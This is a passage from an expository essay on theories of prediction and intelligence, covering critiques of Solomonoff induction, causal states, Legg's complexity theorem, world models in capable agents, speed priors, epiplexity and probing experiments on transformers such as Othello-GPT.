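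The troublesome sequence can be simple. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability of a 1 from how often 1s have come up, after adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the count. Its first estimate is 1/2, so Putnam's procedure makes the first digit 0. The estimate then drops to 1/3, so the second digit is 1. The next two estimates are 1/2 and 2/5, so the next two digits are 0 and 1. The sequence continues as 0101 forever, and the predictor never learns this obvious pattern.

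Solomonoff's mixture escapes Putnam's argument because no computer can run it. A computer can calculate approximations that converge to the right probability, but it can't determine how close the current one is, so anyone who wants a forecast has to stop at some point. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, we can't carry out the procedure. He concludes that there is no universal method of prediction, and that it doesn't help to say the mixture comes close to being one.

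### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection about machines by pointing out that different Solomonoff mixtures converge as data come in. They answer the objection about computability by pointing out that we can use approximations. Neth argues that the two answers are incompatible.

The convergence follows from a theorem that if two ways of assigning probabilities to infinite sequences agree on which events have probability zero, then each gives probability 1 to their predictions converging. Any two Solomonoff mixtures meet this condition once we rescale them so that their probabilities add up to 1, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the other's probability.

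Computable approximations needn't satisfy it. By Putnam's argument, each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence can differ from one approximation to another. Suppose one predictor treats every sequence as tosses of a fair coin, and another gives half its weight to the coin and half to "all zeros". If the first ten digits are all zeros, the first predictor still gives another zero a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 0.9995. As the zeros continue, their disagreement about whether every later digit will be zero grows, because the first always gives this a probability of 0 and the second gives it a probability that approaches 1. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two ending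 up in maximal disagreement.

Neth objects that requiring all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid.

A defender could also average the two approximations. The average's regret relative to either of them is at most one bit, so it would quickly learn that all the digits are zeros. Averaging is a good practical choice for anyone who has two particular approximations and can't choose between them. But the average is also computable, so there are sequences it fails to learn. Neth's argument shows only that the convergence theorem no longer guarantees that sensible approximations will converge on the data we actually meet, not that they diverge.

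### How this revives the charge of vacuity

Sterkenburg argued in March 2026 that, for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation such that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's mixture. This argument bears most directly on whether the theory excludes anything.

We can build a machine on which the program "1" runs the predictor that can't learn 0101, and every other program starts with a thousand zeros. The machine is still universal. The usual way to approximate its mixture is to search only programs up to some length, say 500 bits. That search finds only the program "1", so the approximation is exactly the predictor that can't learn 0101.

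The vacuity argument applies here too. We can find a reference machine for any computable system, so "intelligence is approximating Solomonoff's mixture" excludes nothing, just as "intelligence is prediction" excluded nothing because we could find a source for any system. Sterkenburg compares this with Albert's claim that a Bayesian can justify any behaviour after the fact with a convenient prior. He concludes that progress in machine learning could be described as an approach to Solomonoff's ideal whatever state the field was in.

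He thinks the ideal, as advice, amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather have researchers work out what inductive bias their methods have and which data that bias suits.

The revived charge is weaker than the original in one respect, because the full mixture excludes something on every machine. A predictor that treats 0101... as coin tosses forever isn't a Solomonoff mixture on any machine. Even if we put 99.9% of the weight on the coin and leave 0.1% for the ordinary mixture, "alternate" overtakes the coin after about 13 digits. To delay this for a million digits, we would have to give the ordinary mixture a weight of about 2 to the power of minus a million. We are free to do that, so the theory sets no limit on how long a predictor can take to learn a pattern. Every real system has limited data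 and computing time, and for such systems the theory excludes nothing until someone specifies the machine.

### More data and prior knowledge

Neth lists Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) among those who reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. The odd mixture above needed about 30 digits to recover, and a person or a language model has seen billions. Even if the next problem comes with only a few observations, we can treat them as the next few digits of a sequence that begins with everything the learner has already experienced.

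Rathmanner and Hutter's reply works well against a machine that was fixed before the data arrived. If a translator between two programming languages is a hundred thousand bits long, a library of ten billion bits should be more than enough to outweigh the difference in most cases. The reply works less well against a machine chosen afterwards, because however many green emeralds we have seen, we can build a machine that favours "green up to now, then blue". We need a reason other than the data to reject that machine. The reply therefore shows that people who start with reasonable machines will mostly end up agreeing, but it doesn't show what makes a machine reasonable.

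Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the advice to use all our prior knowledge also leaves a choice open. Suppose the past is a long run of zeros. A lifelong learner treats the run as the start of its sequence, so the probability it gives to a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If a learner starts afresh but can look up the run, the probability it gives to a 1 never falls below a fixed level. Its guarantee covers each new episode separately, so it has to hedge against the next one being different. The lifelong learner has the better guarantee for its total loss over all the episodes, but both learners use the same knowledge and neither is making a mistake.

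### Looking for a natural machine, or mixing several

Another possible reply is that some machines are more natural than others. Leike and Hutter describe an unsuccessful attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to find them. Müller considered a process that moves at random from one machine to another, going more often to machines that others can easily simulate, in the hope that it would spend most of its time at the natural ones. He found that the process never settles into a stable pattern.

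We could instead demand short translators to and from some standard machine, which would exclude a machine that hides everything behind a thousand zeros. Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the test would probably also admit some bad machines. For a dogmatic prior that holds the agent to its rule unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator from the ordinary machine needs only about 10 bits. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the rule, which can be as short as "do nothing".

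If we can't choose between machines, we can mix them. Give the ordinary mixture and the odd one from the earlier example a weight of 1/2 each. After 01010101, the combined mixture gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, because both halves have predicted equally well so far. If the digits go on alternating, the ninth adds 1 bit to its loss, and its total loss never exceeds 4 bits, compared with 3 for the ordinary mixture and 30 for the odd one. Mixing therefore protects against a bad machine while adding little to the loss. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly suggest storing interpreters for several machines where the learner can access them. The learner then predicts about as well as the mixture for each machine, apart from the extra bits needed to identify that machine.

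But a mixture of Solomonoff mixtures is itself a Solomonoff mixture on some other machine, so mixing doesn't avoid the choice. We still have to decide which machines to include and how much weight to give each. Someone who included a thousand gruesome machines and one ordinary one would get gruesome predictions for a while.

### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues give up on finding an absolute notion of simplicity and instead use accessibility, which is how easily a particular learner can obtain a method, given everything it can look up. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who argues that a learner should try to do about as well as any method available to it and needn't worry about methods that nobody could have used.

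They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. A pointer to *Hamlet* could be the full text, a compressed file, a one-line command that downloads the play, or just the title if the reader knows the play by heart. The right measure depends on the reader's situation. An AI program with a command line and an internet connection can reach a software library with a few words, but no short command will give it next year's share prices. They call this situation the learner's information vantage point, and represent it as a reference machine *U* and a store of background information *q* that programs can consult.

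This gives a reason to prefer *f₁*(*x*) = *x* to the cubic rule *f₂* in the earlier example with the numbers 4, 8 and 11. Anyone could write a method that settles on *f₁* after the first observation, but a method that settles on *f₂* that early would have to contain information equivalent to the other two observations, which nobody had yet.

Their main theorem, which they number 3, replaces the length of a rival's program with something more relevant. Let *Mᵠ* be the Solomonoff mixture on *U* with access to *q*, let *μₚ* be a rival predictor with code *p*, and let *L* be the total log loss on the data *x*. Then

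$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)-MI^p(q:x)+c\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c'$$

where *c* and *c′* depend only on *U*, and

$$MI^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

is the number of bits the mixture would save on *x* if it could look up the rival's code *p* as well as *q*. In words, a rival can beat the mixture only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the mixture couldn't look up. The subtracted term is the reverse, the information about the data that is in *q* but not in the rival.

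A mixture with access to *p* can run the rival, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The proof then only needs to compare a mixture with access to *p* and one with access to *q*. If each also receives the other's information, their losses are equal up to a constant. The original gap between their losses is therefore, up to a constant, the difference between how much the added information reduces each one's loss, which is the difference between the two terms in the theorem.

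Suppose the data are a thousand coin tosses that have already been recorded. If the rival's code contains that record, the mixture would save about a thousand bits by looking it up, so the rival can win by that much. If the code instead contains ten billion bits unrelated to the tosses, looking them up saves nothing, and the rival can win by no more than a constant. The older bound, based on the length of the rival's program, would have allowed a lead of ten billion bits.

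A companion theorem rules out inventing a better predictor with a short program. If a program of 20 bits uses the background information and coin tosses to generate a predictor, then on average the predictor contains at most about 20 bits of extra information about the data. A lucky guess can do better, but each further bit roughly halves the probability. Ebtekar and colleagues add the assumption that physical processes, including engineers, are computable. Under that assumption, an engineer can only pass on information about the data that she already has access to.

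### Has the content only moved?

Mathematically, choosing *q* is still a way of choosing a reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that if the background information is finite, we could build it into another universal machine, and their mixture would then be the ordinary Solomonoff mixture on that machine. A critic who could pick any *q* after seeing the data could rig the result just as before.

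But *q* has an interpretation that a bare machine doesn't. Whether a system can look up a certain file is a fact about the system that we can check. Someone who defends the rule "green up to now, then blue" by appealing to a gruesome machine has to show where the learner could have found that machine. Some economists replied to "anything goes" in roughly this way, by restricting people's priors with assumptions about what people know. This reply restores content to the theory to the extent that we can establish, independently of a learner's predictions, what the learner has access to.

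But the arrangement of the information matters as well as its content. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book and is useless because directions to a book would be as long as the book. It would be useful if someone had put *Hamlet* on an altar, since the directions to it would then be short. With their suggested code for numbers, pointing to address 1 in the store takes 1 bit and pointing to address one billion takes 59. So if two rival climate models are both too long to write out afresh, their positions on the disk could shift the initial odds between them by a factor of 2⁵⁸. Enough data would correct this, but in the earlier example a handicap of only 27 bits reversed a prediction.

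The guarantee is also narrower than it may sound. It covers only log loss. If a learner using the mixture has to predict 0 or 1 each time, a sequence built against it by Putnam's method makes it wrong on every digit, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. The guarantee also doesn't account for computing time. The prime factors of a huge number count as accessible to anyone who has the number, because a short program can eventually find them, even if that takes billions of years. Finally, the guarantee is only that no accessible rival does much better. A learner whose library contained only astrology might predict terribly and still have the same guarantee.

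That last feature could be an advantage for a definition of intelligence. If we score each system against the mixture for its own vantage point, we measure how well it uses the information it can look up, rather than how much it has. A student with a few books and a professor with a large library could both get full marks, which fits the ordinary distinction between being clever and being well informed. But we then have to decide what counts as part of the learner and what counts as background information. Ebtekar and colleagues allow the background information to include a trained network's weights. If we treat a language model's weights this way, the score measures only what the model does with new text. The same model could rank very differently if we counted the weights as part of the learner, because the score would then also include everything it learned in training.

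## Theorems on what an accurate predictor must contain

The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues measures how much extra information a system needs to beat universal induction, but it doesn't specify what that information is or how the system holds it. For a given source, other theorems identify distinctions that every optimal predictor has to make. These theorems are the strongest evidence that prediction implies structure in the sense of internal representations.

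### Causal states

To predict a bus that comes exactly every ten minutes, we need to know how long ago the last one came. We can forget all the earlier buses, because they make no difference to what happens next. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, turn this idea into a definition. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

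$$\epsilon(x)=\{x' : P(\text{future}\mid x')=P(\text{future}\mid x)\ \text{for every possible future}\}$$

Here *x* is a past and *ε*(*x*) is its causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield compare this way of sorting pasts into groups with every other way, and prove three results:

- Someone who knows only the current causal state can predict as well as someone who knows the whole past.
- If another sorting predicts equally well, each of its groups lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts that have zero probability.
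- Of all the sortings that predict equally well, the causal states take the least memory. Any sorting that takes equally little is the same one with different labels.

Memory here means the average number of bits needed to record which group the current past belongs to.

The earlier proof about log loss shows why the groups can't be coarser. A predictor that groups together two pasts that imply different probabilities for the future must make the same forecast after both. That forecast can't match both sets of probabilities, so the predictor's expected log loss is higher than necessary after at least one of the pasts.

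These results assume a source that emits separate symbols one at a time and whose statistics never change. They also assume that the predictor has the exact probabilities and uses only the source's own past. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect that they could relax some of these conditions, but real sources, such as a person's lifetime of experience, are far from meeting them.

### A source that never emits two zeros in a row

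Suppose a source emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that it always emits 1 after a 0. Pasts that end in the same symbol give the same probabilities for what comes next, so the source has two causal states, and a predictor needs only the last symbol.

Half of the 1s are followed by a 0, and every 0 comes immediately after a 1, so in the long run there are half as many 0s as 1s. A predictor without memory does best by always giving 0 a probability of 1/3. Its average loss is (1/3) × 1.58 + (2/3) × 0.58 = 0.92 bits per symbol. A predictor that remembers the last symbol loses 1 bit after each 1 and nothing after each 0, which averages 0.67 bits per symbol.

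Two machines can both reach 0.67 with different sets of states. One has a state for each possible last symbol. The other has a state for each possible last pair of symbols (01, 10 or 11).

| Machine | What it remembers | Average loss per symbol | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Nothing | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |
| Two states | The last symbol | 0.67 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Three states | The last two symbols | 0.67 bits | 1.58 bits |

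The three-state machine makes the same forecast after 01 as after 11, so it could use one state for both pasts. The extra state doesn't affect its predictions. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that anyone can make a machine's internal states more elaborate in this way without changing its output. The two-state machine could also be implemented with a light switch, a mark on paper or a pattern of activity in a thousand neurons. To predict this source optimally, a system must distinguish pasts that end in 0 from pasts that end in 1, but it can do so in any way.

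The theorem is about optimal predictors, but the example also constrains imperfect ones. A system that ignores earlier symbols can't average less than 0.92 bits, so any system that averages 0.8 bits must use some information about them.

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) locates a complex system's "architecture" in its causal states, a notion of structure that comes from asking how to predict optimally. This architecture belongs to the source being predicted. A fair coin has only one causal state, so its best predictor needs no memory. Defining intelligence as prediction therefore implies nothing about memory on its own, and the distinctions an intelligent system needs depend on the source.

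### Does this add anything to the function?

A critic could object that the causal states only restate which function an optimal predictor computes. We already knew that the predictor's outputs must differ when two pasts call for different forecasts.

The objection overlooks distinctions that affect later forecasts but not the current one. For example, a source might produce three symbols each round by tossing a fair coin twice and then repeating the first result. After the first toss, the right forecast for the next symbol is 1/2 for each value, whatever the toss was. A predictor that discarded the first toss would have an average log loss of 3 bits a round, while one that kept it would have a loss of 2. So to predict accurately, a system that can't reread its past must keep a distinction in its internal state that doesn't show in its current forecast.

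A system that can reread its past doesn't need to carry information about it forward. A language model, for example, has the earlier text in its input, so in principle it could ignore the first toss until it needed to copy it. Researchers have to examine the internals of trained networks to find out whether they carry such distinctions forward anyway.

### Sources with hidden states

In the examples so far, the last few symbols reveal everything that matters about the source, but often they don't. Suppose a machine holds two coins. Coin A lands on 1 in 90% of tosses, and coin B does so in 10%. At each step, the machine tosses one coin, reports only the result, and then has a 10% chance of switching to the other coin.

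The best we can do is keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything we have seen. After each result, we multiply each coin's probability by the chance of that coin producing the result, and rescale so the two add up to 1. Then we allow for the possible switch. If we start at 50% for each coin and see a 1, coin A's probability rises to 90%. Allowing for the switch then lowers it to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

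| Results so far | Probability that the next toss uses coin A | Probability that the next result is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Two pasts that lead to the same belief state imply the same future, so they belong to the same causal state. Here the reverse is also true, since different beliefs lead to different forecasts. The source has only two hidden states but infinitely many causal states, because each further 1 in an unbroken run raises coin A's probability slightly, towards a limit of about 0.889 that it never reaches. Shalizi and Crutchfield allow for infinitely many causal states, and mention sources whose causal states form a continuum.

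A finite memory can't distinguish infinitely many beliefs, but a predictor that treated a belief of 0.889 as 0.888 would lose only about three millionths of a bit more on the next symbol. A near-optimal predictor can therefore use an approximation of the belief state, and the theorem about optimal predictors doesn't determine how accurate that approximation must be.

A predictor of this source also doesn't need anything we would recognize as a belief about coins. It could instead store the forecast in the table's last column, because each forecast corresponds to exactly one belief. It would then have all the information in the belief state without representing coin A as an object. If both coins were fair, the hidden state would not affect the results, and a perfect predictor could ignore it. A predictor has to reflect the source's workings only to the extent that they affect what the source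 emits.

### Why powerful computable predictors must be complex

Causal states depend on the source, but one theorem applies to any predictor that can learn a wide enough range of sources. No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture, so in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a short program that computers can run could do nearly as well by learning to predict every reasonably simple sequence, and he proved that none could.

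In Legg's set-up, a predictor names the next digit, and it learns a sequence if its predictions are all correct from some point on. It can take as long as it likes and make any finite number of mistakes first. His proof adds a count of program length to the procedure that Putnam used against Carnap:

1. To produce Putnam's sequence for a given predictor, a program only has to run the predictor and flip each answer. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the predictor's own plus a small constant.
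2. Suppose the predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It is always wrong about the flipped sequence, so that sequence's complexity is more than *n*.
3. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least *n*, minus the small constant.

So a program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long. The same argument works if we measure complexity in a way that counts running time, because flipping a predicted digit takes almost no time. Legg also argues that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what we can prove about such predictors.

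The theorem sets a minimum length for a powerful predictor's program but doesn't require the program to contain concepts, modules or facts about the world, as Legg's construction of a predictor that nearly meets the limit suggests. Some programs of up to *n* bits produce digits forever, and others get stuck. The predictor stores the number that go on forever, *h*, and runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have produced enough digits. It then picks one whose output matches the data so far and uses that output to predict the next digit. The search routine is short, so nearly all of the million bits are used to store *h*.

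The theorem also doesn't imply that a complex sequence needs a complex predictor. A program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and then continues with zeros forever. And the sequence that defeats a given predictor is built from that predictor, so an engineer who wants to forecast the weather may never meet one and can reasonably hope that a simpler program will do.

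### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The umbrella case showed that a system can predict well without steering well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask in *General agents contain world models* whether a system can steer well without being able to predict. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could. He thought that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing its surroundings internally.

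Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see. Every state is reachable from every other, the agent always has at least two actions, and the chances of moving between states never change. The agent's goal is a series of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent counts as capable if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. An agent with a *δ* of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

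The theorem is that anyone who knows how such an agent acts can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and *P̂* is the estimate, then

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 1/2, a perfect agent that can handle 201 sub-goals gives an estimate within 0.05 of the truth. If the agent's *δ* is 0.5 instead, the estimate is within 0.07. With only two sub-goals, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.71, which is too loose to be useful.

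The method is to offer the agent a series of choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. We give the robot the goal of pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and it has to commit to one of these options. When *r* is 20, a capable robot picks "more than 20". When *r* is 90, it picks "at most 90". If we raise *r* one step at a time, a perfect robot switches at 70, so we can read the probability from the switching point. An imperfect robot switches somewhere nearby, so the estimate gets worse as *δ* grows.

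Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The average error was still low, and it shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know less. To get through one of two doors on the first push, for example, a robot needs to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful estimate of the probabilities from the actions of a perfect agent of this kind.

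This result avoids a weakness of earlier arguments. In Zambrano's umbrella example, an observer could make any behaviour look rational by inventing suitable beliefs and preferences. In this result, the experimenter sets the goals, and the probabilities recovered are the environment's real ones. A well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby supposedly showed that every good controller of a system is a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, on Conant and Ashby's account, a controller that took the same action in every state could count as a model. That would make the claim vacuous, like the claim of rationality in the umbrella example. Their own theorem avoids this problem because a model that gives the door a 20% chance of opening is wrong.

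The theorem requires an agent to contain a world model only in a weak sense. It applies to the agent's policy, the rule that connects each history and goal with an action, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A table in the style of Block's conversation machine, with the right action for every history and goal, would satisfy the theorem equally well. Someone could recover the door's probability from the table even if the number 0.7 appeared nowhere in it. The theorem therefore rules out Brooks's claim that a reactive agent avoids having to learn how the world behaves, at least if the agent pursues distant goals, but leaves open his claim that it needs no separate component that represents the world.

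The recovered model also has gaps. An agent with a limited horizon may know almost nothing about rare transitions, because the possible error can be large relative to a tiny probability. It may also not know which variables cause which. Suppose the air pressure and a barometer's needle change in the same time step, and no action moves either alone. The transition probabilities are then the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, so an agent can reach every goal perfectly without knowing which is true. The agent would need to know the direction of causation if someone later jammed the needle.

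The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which no robot or person does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove that assumption.

### Speed priors

Apart from the finite memories above, these arguments put no limit on the resources a predictor can use. A limit on computing time changes which predictor is best, and therefore what the best predictor must contain.

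One approach is to keep Solomonoff's mixture but give slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that gives a string *x* the weight

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. As before, *ℓ*(*p*) is the program's length in bits, and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps it takes to print *x*. Doubling a program's running time therefore reduces its contribution to the sum as much as adding one bit to its length.

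Suppose a 20-bit program takes a billion steps to print the observations so far, a 35-bit program takes a thousand, and the two then print different next digits. Solomonoff's mixture gives the short program about 33,000 times the weight of the long one. The speed prior also penalises running time, which cuts the short program's relative weight by a factor of a million and leaves the long program with about 30 times the weight of the short one. The two predictors therefore make opposite forecasts from the same data.

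A speed prior changes the inductive bias by penalizing slow programs as well as long ones. Solomonoff's mixture already gives little weight to Block's huge table of conversations. The speed prior also penalizes his computer that tracks every particle in a person's body, which might have a short program but would run far too slowly. It favours programs that are short because they exploit regularities and fast because they skip most of the detail. Such programs fit most people's idea of intelligence better than either of Block's machines, but the prior still doesn't determine which regularities a program uses or how.

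Filan and colleagues show that a predictor based on the speed prior learns well when the time its source needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the output. If such a source involves no chance, the number of wrong predictions grows at most like the logarithm of the number of digits. They also prove that no program with this kind of limit on its running time can compute the speed prior, even approximately. If one could, a fast source could use it to output the opposite of every prediction. The predictor would then always be wrong on a source where it should make only a few mistakes. Like Solomonoff's mixture, the speed prior can't belong to the class of things it learns to predict.

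### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure directly how much a predictor with limited time should contain. They consider all programs *P* that can give probabilities for the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one with the lowest total of program length and expected log loss:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\left\{\ell(P)+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

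The length of this best program is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the part of the data worth learning within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy measures the part that still looks random.

For the source that never emits two zeros in a row, suppose that the instruction to remember the last symbol adds 20 bits to a program. It saves about 0.25 bits per symbol, so the best program includes it for a million symbols, where it saves about 250,000 bits, but not for 40 symbols, where it saves only 10. This measure can therefore favour a predictor that ignores a real causal state when there is too little data for the bits saved to exceed the bits added.

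Computing time makes a larger difference. Pseudorandom generators are programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.) Suppose one stretches a 128-bit key into a million binary digits. A predictor with unlimited time can try every key, identify the right one early in the string, and predict the rest perfectly. A fast predictor can do no better than to treat the digits as coin tosses, so its total loss is about a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that, for fast observers, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly as large as possible and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The fast predictor should therefore contain nothing about the generator that produced the string.

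Limited time can also make the best predictor contain more than the source does. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A predictor with unlimited time needs only that rule and the starting grid. But recognizable objects often appear on the grid, such as the glider, a group of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps, a predictor that includes the glider's motion can shift it 1,000 squares diagonally instead of updating the whole grid 4,000 times. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer with limited time would learn such objects and how they behave, although they aren't part of the rule.

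This is the best reason so far to expect a good predictor to have something like concepts. It also weakens the idea that a predictor's contents simply mirror the source, since they depend partly on how much computing power the predictor has. But epiplexity is only a number of bits, so it wouldn't distinguish between two programs of the same length that predict the grid equally well, even though they could divide it into different objects.

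The proven results are also much weaker than the example suggests. Finzi and colleagues show that, if secure cryptography is possible, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. That guarantees very little, because the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. They believe that natural data such as text contain far more learnable structure, but their evidence comes from training neural networks.

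## Experiments on the insides of trained predictors

A transformer can reread the earlier text, so the theorems don't settle whether it carries forward the distinctions an optimal predictor needs. To find out, researchers train transformers on fully understood sources, such as board games, and then examine the trained networks.

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each of its layers reads from this list and adds to it. Researchers usually examine these numbers with a probe, a small separate model trained to estimate some quantity from them. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers, so it succeeds only if such a sum closely approximates the quantity. Researchers often measure a probe's success by R², the share of the variation in the quantity that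 its estimates account for, which is 1 for a perfect probe.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on small sources with hidden states and looked for the belief states with a linear probe. Their first source has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. Each belief about its hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs together form a fractal. The researchers found nearly the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional residual stream. It emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so it wasn't just an artifact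 of fitting the probe.

This source is a weak test because similar beliefs about it come with similar forecasts for the next symbol. The network has to produce the forecast, so a probe could find the beliefs just by finding the forecasts. A second source separates beliefs from forecasts. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a forecast for the next bit and differ only in their later forecasts. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between the next-bit forecasts. The network keeps distinctions that its next forecast doesn't need. The probe found these distinctions only when it could use all the layers together, which makes sense if the last layer drops whatever the next forecast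 doesn't need.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why a weighted sum might be enough to find a belief. The probability of any future string is itself a weighted sum of the belief's entries, with weights that depend only on the string. Two contexts that produce nearly the same belief therefore lead to nearly the same forecast of everything that follows. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), belief states also match causal states one to one unless the description of the source contains redundant hidden states, so in most cases the probe's target is the minimum information an optimal predictor needs.

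A network with only a short memory could appear to track a belief state. In the earlier example with two bent coins, the belief in coin A is 0.85 after the results 0, 1, 1 and 0.89 after 1, 1, 1. A predictor that stored only the last two results would make the same prediction in both cases, and it would be only slightly less accurate. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore compares the predictions and representations of large language models with those of short-memory predictors, instead of counting any successful readout as evidence of belief tracking.

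*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) runs the test on text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered one language model through eight hidden states arranged in a ring while it wrote documents, then trained a second model on those documents. A linear probe could read an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state from the second model, with some noise. But the probe did nearly as well, within about 0.08 in R², on a control model that had seen the eight states just as often without the rule for moving between them. The probe may therefore rely mostly on information about the kind of text being read, and only a little on information about how one state leads to the next.

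A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the predictions change to match.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this network has 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and picks a legal move more than 99% of the time. A non-linear probe could accurately recover the contents of the board from the network, but linear probes did poorly. In some situations, editing the network's internal representation of the board changed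 the moves it predicted.

A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues corrected part of this result in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A linear probe works well if it classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as "black", "white" or "empty". If black is +1 and white is −1, both for the disc and for the player about to move, then a disc is "mine" when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum can compute a product, so a network can make one set of labels easy for a linear probe to read and the other impossible. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them on the black and white labels. The new labels also suit the task, since the rules are the same for both players.

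Probes can recover the board from quite different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models' board features were very similar. This is good evidence that predictors of the same source can learn similar representations, although nearly all of these networks are transformers.

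It's less clear how the networks get from the board to a move. Nanda and colleagues found hints of several separate mechanisms for picking legal moves near the end of the game. Other researchers have described Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics", or a collection of special-purpose rules. A network could represent the board accurately and still use such rules to update or read that representation.

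### The map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for a world model by examining what transformers output. They mapped Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and its turns so far. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

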